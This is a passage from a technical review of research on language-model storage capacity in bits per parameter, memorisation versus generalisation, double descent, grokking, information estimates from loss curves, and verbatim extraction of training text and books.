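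These causes don't fully explain the gap between 2 bits per parameter for biographies and 3.5 for random strings. The kind of task must also matter, but not in an obvious way, since *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 for random labels, while Collins and colleagues found 5 for the same sort of material.

### The claim that storage grows exponentially with width

In October 2026, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues at Purdue University challenged the idea of proportional storage in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* They argued that earlier studies found a linear relation because their models were trained too briefly and tuned too little. With better training, they found that the number of facts a transformer can store grows exponentially with its width.

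Their facts were random triples such as (Paris, capital of, France). Each dataset had n entities and three relations, with one randomly chosen answer for each entity-relation pair, giving 3n facts. Every entity was a single token with its own row in the embedding table. For each dataset, the team looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn every fact. A search program tried 60 combinations of settings for each of two learning-rate schedules. Each run lasted up to 40,000 updates, and every update used the whole dataset.

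Across 11 datasets, from 45 to 49,920 facts, the smallest sufficient width followed

$$d = 2.756\,\ln(\text{facts} + 80.6) - 10.09$$

The number of non-embedding parameters is about 12d², so under this formula this number grows only as the square of a logarithm. A statistical test rejected a power law, but that result depends on the largest datasets, because a power law still fitted acceptably up to 6,240 facts.

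Basareh and colleagues then repeated the experiment, tuning only the learning rate and batch size, as in earlier work. The required width was far greater and grew roughly as the number of facts to the power 0.75. This shows that poor tuning can make a model's capacity look smaller than it is. It doesn't reproduce the earlier studies, however, because the number of non-embedding parameters grew as about the 1.5th power of the number of facts, which is worse than linear. Brief training also probably doesn't explain Morris and colleagues' plateau, because they trained on each string more times than Basareh and colleagues trained on any fact.

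Better tuning also let models use structure in the data. If Anna is Ben's sibling, Ben is Anna's sibling, so a model that uses this symmetry needs to store only one of the two facts. With the limited search, models needed the same width for datasets full of such symmetric pairs as for unstructured ones, but with the full search they needed less width for the symmetric datasets once these had at least 360 facts. Incomplete tuning may partly explain why Lu and colleagues found that their models stored a fact and its reverse as if the two were unrelated.

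### Counting the bits

The embedding table accounts for the apparent conflict between the exponential claim and the counting limit at the start of this section, which allows only linear growth at a fixed precision.

The largest dataset has 49,920 facts, with 16,640 possible answers to each. Each fact contains log₂ 16,640, or 14.0 bits, so the dataset contains about 700,000 bits. The transformer that learned it had a width of 19 and 4,617 non-embedding parameters. Even at 32 bits each, those parameters can hold only 148,000 bits. At least 79 per cent of the information must therefore be in the embedding table, which has one row for each entity and each relation, or about 316,000 numbers.

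Basareh and colleagues made the same comparison for every dataset. These are four of the results:

| Facts | Information in bits | Smallest width (average) | Bits per non-embedding parameter | Bits per parameter with embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 176 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 780 | 6,257 | 9.0 | 5.7 | 1.80 |
| 6,240 | 68,780 | 14.3 | 25.7 | 2.11 |
| 49,920 | 700,000 | 19.0 | 151.6 | 2.18 |

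With embeddings included, storage levels off at 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter once there are at least 1,560 facts. This is almost the same as Allen-Zhu and Li's figure, even with up to 40 times as many exposures.

In fact, a constant number of bits per parameter predicts the logarithm. Each entity has R facts, one for each relation, and each of those contains log₂ n bits. If the entity's row holds all of them, and each number in the row holds c bits, then

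$$d \approx \frac{R\,\log_2 n}{c}$$

In the largest dataset, each entity has 3 × 14.0 = 42 bits of facts and a row of 19 numbers, or 2.2 bits per number. Doubling the number of entities doubles the number of rows but adds only one bit to each fact, so the rows barely need to get longer. The network stays small because the added parameters go into the table.

Two further experiments in the same paper support this reading. In one, Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 but went from 9,216 entities with one relation to 96 entities with 96 relations. This cut the number of tokens in the embedding table by a factor of 48, and the required width rose from 6 to 45. Totals calculated from the published widths show that storage changed little, from 2.2 to 1.8 bits per parameter, even though about three-quarters of the parameters in the 96-relation model were outside the table.

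The other experiment kept the width at 8 and added layers. The number of facts rose from 730 with one layer to 4,850 with 16, about 6.6 times as many. The total number of parameters also grew less than 16-fold, because the embedding table is a large part of such narrow models and doesn't grow in proportion to the number of layers. Each of these models held between 1.9 and 2.4 bits per parameter when all parameters are counted.

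The constant varies between designs, though. A version based on the newer OLMo-3 model learned 6,240 facts at a width of 6, while the GPT-2 version needed a width of 14. The OLMo-3 version holds about 5 bits per parameter if it uses one table for both input and output, as the GPT-2 version did, or 2.7 if it uses two.

### How the embedding table stores facts

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, explained how the table can do this. They too trained one-layer transformers on random facts, and found that each person's row was roughly a sum of vectors, one for each of that person's attributes. The MLP then picked out the queried attribute. They froze a trained network and replaced its rows with new ones calculated for a different set of facts. The network could recall many of the new facts without further training, so its MLP had learned how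 to look facts up, and the rows stored the facts.

They also tried freezing the embedding table at random values, which forced the other parameters to store the facts. The required width then grew as a power of the number of entities instead of a logarithm. When the MLP widened along with the rest of the network, the power was about one half. The MLP's parameters grow as the square of the width, so their number was again proportional to the number of facts. Ravfogel and colleagues wrote that the total parameter count of their logarithmic construction is "similar" to that of earlier ones, so the construction changes which parameters store the facts.

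Theoretical results are consistent with this when capacity is counted in bits. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that a one-layer transformer with fixed random embeddings can recall every fact if the number of parameters in its attention or its MLP grows in proportion to the number of facts, apart from logarithmic factors. *Next-token prediction capacity* (2024) gives a steeper requirement, proportional to the number of contexts times the number of possible tokens, because the model must produce a full set of probabilities after each context, not just one right answer.

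Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, appear to contradict both by proving that a transformer can memorise labels for N sequences with only about √N parameters, provided that the inputs are not too close together. Basareh and colleagues cite this as evidence that linear scaling falls far short of what is possible. But each parameter in the construction also needs about √N bits. A million yes-or-no labels would take about a thousand parameters of about a thousand bits each, so the total is still about a million bits, as Kajitsuka and Sato themselves point out. A real model with 16 bits per parameter can't make the same saving.

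A conventional language model can't rely on its embedding table as these small transformers did. Its vocabulary is fixed, and most names of people and companies span several tokens, so these entities don't each have a row. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for attributes in five pretrained models and found them easiest to read from the activations about halfway to four-fifths of the way through the layers, with a weaker signal in the input embeddings. Those models presumably build something like an entity's row as they process its name, and the parameters that build it must hold the facts.

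If Wikidata's 15 billion facts are treated as three facts for each of 5 billion entities, the formula predicts a width of about 54. The model would need only 36,000 non-embedding parameters, but about 270 billion in its embedding table. These numbers are only an illustration, because they extrapolate from a result for 49,920 facts to 300,000 times as many, but the model would still have to store the facts somewhere.

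### What is left of proportional storage

Storage is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, including embeddings, when precision, design and training stay the same. This holds in experiments on transformers with about 80,000 to half a billion parameters, and the results of Basareh and colleagues fit it well from about 1,500 facts upwards. At a fixed precision, storage can't grow faster than the number of parameters indefinitely. This is reasonable support for the storage premise of the two-part interpretation, although today's leading models are far larger than those in the experiments.

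The evidence doesn't support a single number of bits per parameter. In the main transformer experiments, the values range from about 0.5 to 4, so a model with 8 billion parameters might hold from 4 billion to 32 billion bits. The parameter count N in Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law isn't a direct measure of storage either, because it leaves out the embeddings.

Capacity may not limit recall of facts that appear only a few times in the training text. Models trained on the biographies needed 1,000 exposures per fact to reach 2 bits per parameter, and a model with plenty of unused capacity can still fail to learn a fact that appears twice. This may help explain why Gopher recalls facts less well than the much smaller Chinchilla.

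## What happens when the data hold more than the model can store

Language models train on far more text than they could store. At a loss of 1.97 nats per token, Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens contain about 4 trillion bits. If each of its 70 billion parameters can hold 3.6 bits, the model can store about 250 billion bits, or a sixteenth of the total. The fourth premise of the two-part interpretation is that a model that can't store all its training data has to generalise.

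### Memorising web text

The most direct evidence for this premise comes from Morris and colleagues, who repeated their capacity experiment with text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, instead of random strings. They cut the text into sequences of 64 tokens and removed duplicates, because at that length 1 to 2 per cent of the sequences were identical to another one. They then trained models of different sizes on datasets of different sizes.

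As the dataset grew, unintended memorisation (measured against the best model available) rose until the data held about as much information as the model could store, and then fell. Test loss also rose as the dataset approached that point, and fell rapidly beyond it. The turning point was roughly 100,000 sequences, or 6.4 million tokens, and varied somewhat with the size of the model.

Morris and colleagues offer "one theory" of why this happens, which is that a model unable to memorise examples individually "is forced to share information between datapoints to save capacity". Their results fit the theory but don't test it, because a larger dataset also gives the model more varied text. That lowers the test loss of almost any model, whether or not it is full, since the accidental details of each example count for less. A cleaner test would keep the data fixed and shrink the model.

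Their random strings show that shortage isn't enough by itself. With no patterns to share, memorisation levelled off at capacity and stayed there.

The same caution applies to another of their measurements. They tried to tell training sequences from unseen ones by loss alone. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect detection 1. For a model with 1.56 billion parameters, the test scored 0.96 when the training set had 19 million sequences, or about 0.8 tokens per parameter. With 171 million sequences, or 7 tokens per parameter, it scored only 0.55. Detection also failed on large sets of random strings, where the model was spreading a fixed capacity over more examples, so the drop alone doesn't show that the model had switched from memorising details to learning patterns.

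Other kinds of model go through a similar change. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* describes models whose loss starts very low on small training sets, rises as the set grows, and falls again once the model generalises. The paper also finds that the rates at which a model restores training samples and unseen samples become similar when the training set is large. Larger models have a lower loss after the change, so having more room for memorising did not make them worse at generalising.

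### Double descent

The rise and fall in test loss is an example of double descent. Test loss was traditionally expected to fall as a model grows, then rise as the model becomes able to fit the noise in its training data. In double descent, the loss falls a second time as the model grows further. The idea became well known in machine learning in 2019, but *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it to about three decades earlier.

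Fitting a curve to noisy points shows why prediction error peaks when a model can only just fit its data. A curve with fewer adjustable coefficients than points can't pass through them all, so it smooths over some of the noise. With exactly as many coefficients as points, only one setting of the coefficients fits every point, and the curve usually has to swing wildly between them. With more coefficients than points, infinitely many settings fit perfectly, and training tends to find one that gives a fairly gentle curve.

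*Double Descent as a Lens for Sample Efficiency* (2025) lists three ways to produce double descent: changing the size of the model, the number of training epochs or the size of the dataset. Morris and colleagues changed the size of the dataset, so their models began with more storage than the data needed and ended with less. In the usual version, the second fall in test loss comes from adding parameters to a model that can already fit all its training data. Test loss therefore improves on both sides of the peak, and a shortage of storage can't explain the improvement where storage is plentiful.

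Generalisation may not fully explain why test loss falls again once the data exceed the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues also report double descent on random strings, at the same point. Nobody can predict a new random string, so the lowest possible test loss comes from giving every option equal probability. The loss can fall after the peak only because the model stops making confident wrong guesses. On web text a model can also learn real patterns, but the second descent alone doesn't show that it has.

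Kaplan and colleagues saw no such peak, although their experiments with smaller datasets ranged from far below one token per parameter to more than 30. They pointed out that earlier studies that found a transition did not use early stopping, which ends a run before the model has fitted the noise, and that reaching the transition may take many orders of magnitude more training than usual. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) also gives early stopping as the reason double descent rarely appears in scaling studies of language models.

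If Morris and colleagues trained on web text with the same million updates and batches of 2,048 sequences as in their earlier experiment, a model training on 100,000 sequences saw each one about 20,000 times. A large language model sees most of its text only once or a few times, so there is little reason to expect it to pass through a sharp turning point.

### Grokking and the speed of memorising

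Morris and colleagues wrote in their August 2025 abstract that "grokking" begins when a model's capacity fills. Their abstract for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, under the new title *How much can language models memorize?*, describes the same result without the word. Grokking is when, within one training run, a model gets its training examples right long before unseen ones. Dropping the word was sensible because the web text experiment compared separate models trained on different amounts of data.

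*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* examines whether a model's capacity determines when grokking happens. The task is division modulo a prime number p. With p = 7, for instance, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. A model trains on half of the possible questions and is tested on the other half. It can memorise the answers in the training half, but it has to learn a rule to answer the rest.

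For p = 113 there are 6,328 training questions, and memorising the answers as if they were random would take about 43,000 bits. These small transformers hold 0.785 bits per parameter, so a model needs about 55,000 parameters to memorise all the answers. If a shortage of capacity forces a model to learn the rule, models below that size should learn it straight away and models above it should memorise first.

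The results only partly agree:

- The smallest models learned neither the answers nor the rule.
- The first models to succeed on both halves were slightly too small to memorise the answers, for several of the primes. They must have found something more compact than a table, as the premise predicts.
- Somewhat larger models had room for the whole table and still learned the rule without delay.
- Only larger models again memorised first and generalised later.

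The study explains this by speed. It measures how long a model takes to memorise an equally large set of random answers, and how long it takes to learn the rule. Memorising slows down sharply as the data take up more of the model. If f is the fraction of capacity that the data would fill, then

$$\text{epochs to memorise} \approx 12.1 \times e^{11.1 f}$$

A model takes about 37 epochs to memorise data that fill a tenth of its capacity, and about 3,100 to memorise data that fill half of it. A model with more than enough capacity to store the answers can therefore still learn the rule first, because memorising would take longer. Grokking should begin at the model size where memorising becomes faster than learning the rule.

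Across ten primes, the predicted sizes ranked in almost the same order as the observed ones (a correlation of 0.988), though grokking began in models about a third smaller than predicted. According to the fitted formulas, no model of any size would grok consistently above p ≈ 168. This was roughly right, with no exceptions at 193, 197 or 199 and five at 173, 181 and 191. The numbers won't carry over to language models, because the models and task are tiny and the gap between prediction and observation varies with the training settings. But the idea that a model can learn a rule because memorising is slow might still apply to them.

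*Too Big to Think* (2025) reports that small transformers learned rules for arithmetic that extended to new cases, while larger ones relied on memorised examples. It attributes this difference to the small models' lack of capacity. But larger models also memorise faster, which would explain the same result. For image generators, *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) cites theory that the time needed to start memorising grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. It conjectures that for most practical datasets, this time is longer than any reasonable training run. A model could then generalise throughout its training without ever reaching its storage capacity.

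### Information under the loss curve

Nobody can directly measure how full large language models are, because nobody knows how much of the information in web text is pattern and how much is detail. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) derives a rough estimate from a loss curve, using an older idea called prequential coding.

Suppose a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender uses the model to compress the first token to a length equal to the model's loss on it. The receiver decodes the token, and both train their models on it. They then do the same with the next token, using the slightly better model. By the end, the receiver has the whole text and a copy of the trained model. The total length of the compressed message is the sum of the losses along the way, which is the area under the loss curve.

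If the receiver had had the trained model from the start, the length of the encoded text would have been only D times the final loss. The difference between the two lengths estimates how much information the model gained from the text. On a graph, this difference is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the final loss.

The additive formula gives an approximate value for this area. The irreducible loss and the size term are the same at every point of the run, so they cancel, leaving

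$$I \approx \sum_{k=1}^{D}\big[L(N,k) - L(N,D)\big] \approx \int_0^D \frac{B}{k^{\beta}}\,dk \;-\; D\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}} = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,B\,D^{1-\beta}$$

(The 2025 paper prints the result without the constant B, which affects the total but not how fast it grows.) The right-hand side equals the number of tokens, times the data term, times β/(1 − β), which is 0.58 with the refitted Chinchilla constants. For Chinchilla, 1.4 trillion × 0.075 × 0.58 is about 6 × 10¹⁰ nats, or 9 × 10¹⁰ bits. The same calculation for the three models compared earlier gives:

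| Parameters and tokens | Information absorbed, in bits | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 280 billion and 300 billion (Gopher) | 3.3 × 10¹⁰ | 0.12 |
| 70 billion and 1.4 trillion (Chinchilla) | 8.7 × 10¹⁰ | 1.2 |
| 8 billion and 15 trillion | 3.9 × 10¹¹ | 49 |

On this estimate, Gopher and Chinchilla were both well below capacity. Chinchilla had absorbed more than twice as much information with a quarter of the parameters, which fits its better recall of facts. The third row can't be right, because a 16-bit parameter can't hold 49 bits. At least two-thirds of that information can't be in the model.

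### Why the estimate is too high

One warning sign is that N doesn't appear in the result, so the formula gives the same total for any model trained on the same number of tokens, however small. This comes from the additive formula's assumption that size and data limit the loss separately.

Even with a perfectly measured loss curve, the area would usually be too large, because it counts the same gap repeatedly. Suppose a scientist's birthplace takes 8 bits to store, and a model needs about 1,000 mentions to learn it. Until then, its loss at each mention is up to 8 bits higher than the trained model's. The area could therefore include several thousand bits for this one fact. It also includes anything the model learned early and later forgot.

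The formula fails at the beginning of training, where it predicts a loss far worse than guessing. This error affects only the first few million tokens, which contribute less than 0.1 per cent of Chinchilla's total.

The 2025 paper treats the area as an upper bound on the information in the model. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) more cautiously call it a heuristic in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. The true information would be the length of the shortest possible description of the text and model together, minus the length of the shortest possible description of the text given the model. The loss curve gives only an upper bound on each length, and the difference between two upper bounds can be smaller than the true difference. In their experiments, though, the estimate was typically several times larger than one from a stricter method.

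*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes that stricter method. A student model generates many batches of text, and a teacher model trained on real text selects one for the student to train on. The selection rule makes the chosen batches follow the teacher's probabilities. Anyone with the untrained student and the same random numbers can generate the same batches, so only the teacher's choice has to be transmitted, which takes few bits if the two models nearly agree. The list of choices is enough to rebuild the trained student, so its length in bits is an upper limit on the information in the student.

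For compute-optimal language models, the list came to about 1 bit per parameter. It grew more slowly than the number of parameters, so larger models had fewer bits per parameter. Given a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, these models were less than a third full. The comparison isn't exact, because the list describes a student that imitates an ordinary model, while the capacity figure comes from far longer training on random strings. The list is also longer than necessary because it includes information that the student later forgot.

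Qiu and colleagues also compared models at the same loss and found that the larger ones took fewer bits to describe, across a hundredfold range of sizes. Averaging the predictions of several models had a similar effect. The effect of size probably reflects the greater sample efficiency that Kaplan and colleagues found in larger models.

### Capacity grows faster than the information absorbed

A compute-optimal model ten times larger trains on about ten times as much text. Its capacity grows tenfold, but by the formula above, the information it absorbs grows only as D^0.63, or a little over fourfold. In a 2025 paper, Finzi and colleagues measured this on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The area under the real loss curves grew as roughly N^0.5, or about threefold for each tenfold increase in size. If that trend continues, larger compute-optimal models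 will fill a smaller fraction of their capacity than small ones.

This affects how confidently anyone can say that a model has generalised. A model that takes a million bits to describe can't have recorded the results of a billion coin tosses. If it predicts a billion tokens well, most of its success must come from regularities that also apply to new text. Generalisation bounds turn this reasoning into a guarantee. The one in the 2025 paper has the form

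$$\text{test loss} \;\le\; \text{training loss} + \mathcal{C}\ln V + \Sigma\sqrt{\mathcal{C}} + \sqrt{2\mathcal{C}} + \text{rounding loss}$$

Here 𝒞 is roughly the size of the compressed model in nats divided by the number of training tokens, V is the number of possible tokens, and Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. The rounding loss is the increase in loss from storing each parameter in only a few bits.

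With 50,000 possible tokens, 3 bits per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter, 𝒞 is about 0.1, and the test loss can exceed the training loss by at most about 1.8 nats. This bound is loose, because the real gap tends to be extremely small when a model is trained on its text only once or a few times. But a model that assigned every token equal probability would have a loss of about 11 nats, so the bound still rules out mere memorisation.

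If a model's compressed size were always a fixed number of bits per parameter, 𝒞 would stay the same as compute-optimal models grew, and the guarantee would improve only through its smaller terms. If the information grows more slowly than the text, 𝒞 shrinks and the guarantee gets tighter as the models grow. The loss-curve estimate was too large to help with the Pythia models, and Finzi and colleagues projected that it would do better than simple rounding only at around 20 to 30 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues used a stricter method and got a tighter bound at sizes they could train, and the bound improved as the models grew.

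These bounds use a narrow sense of generalising. They apply to new draws of the next token after the same passages of training text, but not directly to new documents or new kinds of task.

When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on 100 million tokens, the guarantee was best after about one pass. The training loss kept falling after that, but the information in the model rose faster, with no new text to offset the increase. The opposite happens when models and text grow together. Training repeatedly on the same text is much closer to the conditions in which memorising causes double descent.

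### Structure and randomness

The 4 trillion bits in Chinchilla's training text include a great deal that no model needs to store in order to predict new text. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* proposes a way to separate this from what a model can usefully learn. Imagine every program that can assign probabilities to a dataset X within a limit T on computing time. Choose the program P for which the length of the program plus the expected length of the compressed data is smallest:

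$$P^{*} = \arg\min_{P}\Big\{\,|P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big]\Big\}$$

The length of P* is the data's epiplexity, which measures their learnable structure. The expected length of the compressed data is their time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to an observer with that much computing time.

A long run of coin tosses has almost no epiplexity, because a very short program that gives heads and tails equal odds predicts it as well as any other program. The sequence 010101 repeated a million times also has almost none, because a short program predicts it perfectly. A dataset has high epiplexity only if a long program compresses the data enough to save more than the program's extra length.

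The paper illustrates this with cellular automata, in which a simple rule switches the cells in a row on and off. It compares three rules whose programs are equally short. Transformers learned to predict the results of rule 15 almost immediately, and then had nothing more to learn. They made no progress on rule 30, whose results look random. On rule 54, their loss fell slowly for as long as training continued, because its results contain many patterns that take time to learn.

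Among natural data, web text had the most epiplexity, followed by records of chess games and then small photographs. The photographs contained the most information in total, but over 99 per cent of it was random. Even in text, only a tiny fraction of the information was learnable structure. The loss-curve estimate for Chinchilla is also a small share, 87 billion bits out of 4 trillion, or about 2 per cent, and even that is probably too high.

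Chinchilla had far too little capacity to store its training text, but apparently enough for everything it learned from that text. The 98 per cent or so that it did not learn consists mainly of unpredictable choices of wording and detail. During a single pass through the data, memorising such a detail lowers the loss only if something like it comes up again. Memorising most of the text would therefore lower the loss very little, even in a model with plenty of capacity.

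Random in this sense doesn't mean useless, since a phone number that appears only once also counts as random.

Small models trained on enormous amounts of text are the most likely to run out of capacity for what they could learn. The measurements are weakest for these models, since the loss curve gives an impossible 49 bits per parameter for the model with 8 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues found that, for small models trained well past the compute-optimal point, their method was no longer clearly better than counting 4 bits per parameter. That would make sense if such models are much fuller, but it doesn't show whether being full makes them generalise more or only limits how much they learn.

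## How much training text models can repeat word for word

It is hard to count the bits stored in a model trained on real text, but anyone with the model and some of its training text can check whether the model can repeat that text word for word. The results of such checks seem to conflict, since some models can reproduce entire novels, yet for most of the text a large model was trained on, a simple test can't detect that the model was trained on it.

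### Model size, copies and prompt length

An early search of GPT-2's output found about 600 memorised passages from 40 gigabytes of training text. Carlini and colleagues found far more in 2022 by prompting models with excerpts from their training text. They studied the GPT-Neo family, whose models have 125 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection. Most text in the Pile has few copies, so they sampled equal numbers of rare and heavily duplicated passages, the most common of which appeared about 900 times.

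The share of passages that a model could complete rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of three quantities:

- Ten times the parameters added 19 percentage points.
- More copies made a passage more likely to be extractable. Models rarely recited passages with only a few copies, but the model with 2.7 billion parameters completed 54 per cent of those with 100 copies.
- Longer prompts revealed more. The largest model completed 33 per cent of passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65 per cent after 450.

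The rise with size in GPT-Neo must come mostly from memorising rather than better guessing. The team compared GPT-Neo with GPT-2 models, which had trained on different text, and the larger GPT-2 models did no better than the smaller ones.

The percentages above are high because of how the passages were sampled. When passages were drawn at random, with prompts of 950 tokens, the largest GPT-Neo model completed 7 per cent of the passages word for word, the smallest 4 per cent and the largest GPT-2 model 2 per cent. Carlini and colleagues concluded that at least 1 per cent of the Pile could be extracted from the largest GPT-Neo model but not from GPT-2.

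Larger models also recited more in other model families, but the amounts were very different. Meta trained its OPT models on a deduplicated collection that only partly overlapped with the Pile, and the 66-billion-parameter model recited less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) reports that in newer families, too, recitation rises nearly log-linearly with size within each family but differs greatly between families. OLMo 3, for example, recites less than OLMo 2 at the same size, so the number of parameters alone can't predict how much a model will recite.

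### Larger models memorise faster and forget less

In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) tracked memorisation during training in models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. They used a looser test than word-for-word repetition, counting a training token as memorised if the model ranked it as the most probable next token given the real text before it. On 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text, larger models needed fewer passes through the data to memorise 90 per cent of the tokens, even at the same learning rate. Larger models also memorised more before their loss on unseen text began to rise, so overfitting can't fully explain why they memorise more.

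The team measured forgetting by training each model once on a batch of new text and then returning to the usual training data. Accuracy on the batch fell quickly at first and then levelled off, at a higher value in larger models.

Nguyen and colleagues found that larger models memorise random bits faster, as they do language. Random bits contain no patterns to predict, so the larger models' advantage may not be due only to their being better at predicting language. Improvement with practice followed the same power law in models of every size, but continued for longer in larger models.

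### Can a small model show what a large one will memorise?

A company might want to know what a large model will memorise before paying to train it. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) tested whether smaller models could predict this. It used the Pythia family of models, which were all trained on the same text in the same order. A sequence counted as memorised if a model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly.

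| Model | Share of its memorised sequences that the 12-billion model also memorised | Share of the 12-billion model's memorised sequences that it had memorised | Number memorised, relative to the 12-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 95.6% | 19.7% | 21% |
| 410 million | 94.0% | 40.1% | 43% |
| 1.4 billion | 92.6% | 55.4% | 60% |
| 6.9 billion | 88.4% | 79.5% | 90% |

(The last column is the third divided by the second.) If a small model reproduces a sequence, the large one almost certainly will too. But the smallest model misses four-fifths of what the largest one memorises, so its failure to reproduce a sequence is only weak evidence that the largest won't.

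The last column is also relevant to the two-part interpretation, because extraction grows much more slowly than capacity. The largest model has about 170 times as many parameters as the smallest, and presumably about 170 times the capacity, but it reproduces only five times as many sequences word for word.

Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith found a similar pattern in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (November 2026). Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a smaller and often private dataset. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on a million sequences, in a single pass, and ignored any sequence the original model could already reproduce. The share memorised grew as N^0.39 for chatbot conversations, N^0.43 for computer code and N^0.83 for web text, so a model with ten times the parameters memorised between 2.5 and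 6.8 times as much. These power laws fitted better than Carlini and colleagues' straight line against log N, though five model sizes are limited evidence for choosing between curves. Again, the largest model had memorised 93 to 95 per cent of what the smallest had.

Borkar and colleagues also predicted which sequences a model would memorise. They measured the original model's loss on each sequence and how far one training step on it would lower that loss, then trained a classifier on these measurements and the results of one earlier fine-tuning run. For web text, the 1 per cent of sequences that the classifier ranked as most likely to be memorised included 92 to 99 per cent of those that three different models went on to memorise, but for conversations the top 1 per cent included less than a tenth. Removing the riskiest 10 per cent of the code cut the memorisation rate from 3.7 to 1.9 per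 cent, whereas removing a random 10 per cent barely changed it.

Repetition seems to explain much of why models memorise some sequences and not others. The team found that memorised sequences usually shared far more eight-token stretches with the rest of the fine-tuning data than other sequences that were about equally easy for the model to learn. In one group of mathematical texts, the typical count was 4,700 for memorised sequences and 35 for the others.

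### Whole books

Averages over a training set can hide extreme cases. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) examined 200 books and 14 models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They took a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character of each book and calculated the probability that a model given the first 50 tokens would produce exactly the other 50. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1 per cent. To reach that threshold, a model must give each correct token a probability of about 87 per cent on average.

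Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of passages from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books in its training data. But the passages it had memorised covered about 96 per cent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given just the first few words, it generated a nearly exact copy of the book. For most of the 200 books tested, memorised passages covered less than 2 per cent of the text, even though the researchers had deliberately included many popular titles.

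The next table compares *Harry Potter* with *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, in three models trained on both. It gives the share of each book covered by passages that the model has at least a 1 per cent probability of repeating word for word.

| Model | *Harry Potter* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.34% |

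The two Llama models are almost the same size, so the difference between 25 and 91 per cent must come from how Meta trained them or what data it used. Model size has little effect on how much of *Sandman Slim* the models can repeat.

Cooper and colleagues checked their method on text the models could not have memorised. For a novel published after Llama's training ended, the only passages above the threshold were the copyright notice and popular quotations. Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, could reproduce parts of one such book, but these were quotations from the King James Bible, a speech by Barack Obama and similar sources that many websites copy.

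Commercial models can memorise books too. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly exact copies of four whole books, two of them under copyright in the United States.

### What repeated text does to a model

Repetition can make a model worse at predicting new text. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens. 90 per cent of the text appeared once, and the other 10 per cent was a small subset repeated many times. A model with 800 million parameters did worst when the subset was 100 million tokens repeated 100 times, which raised its test loss nearly to that of a model with 340 million parameters.

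Repeating a larger subset a few times did little harm, and so did repeating a tiny subset many thousands of times. The damage was greatest when the model had nearly memorised the repeated text. Hernandez and colleagues suspected that memorising it used up much of the model's capacity.

A rough calculation makes this plausible. Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives a loss of about 3.5 bits per token for a model of this size, so memorising 100 million tokens would take about 350 million bits. That is an eighth of the model's capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter, or more than two-fifths at 1 bit per parameter, the figure for invented biographies after 100 exposures.

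Memorising the repeated data did the most damage to copying, a general skill that a model needs to reuse a name or phrase from earlier in a text. When only 3 per cent of the training data was repeated, some models copied a paragraph as badly as models a third of their size, though their overall loss matched that of models no more than 15 per cent smaller.

Repeating the whole dataset a few times is much safer. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to find out how many epochs are useful. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes through 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than one that made a single pass through 178 billion. They replaced D in the additive formula with an effective amount of data:

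$$D' = U\left[1 + R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)\right]$$

Here U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is estimated at about 15. By this formula, four epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text and sixteen are worth 10.5. However many epochs are run, they are never worth more than 16 epochs of fresh text.

Later work supports the advice about four epochs but not the shape of the curve. The formula implies that further repeats eventually stop helping but never do harm. Kim and colleagues and *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) both report that the loss starts to rise after too many epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues had also seen this, but left most such runs out of their fit.

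Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count repeated tokens as fresh and then add a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form, the penalty is

$$P \times R \times \frac{N}{U}$$

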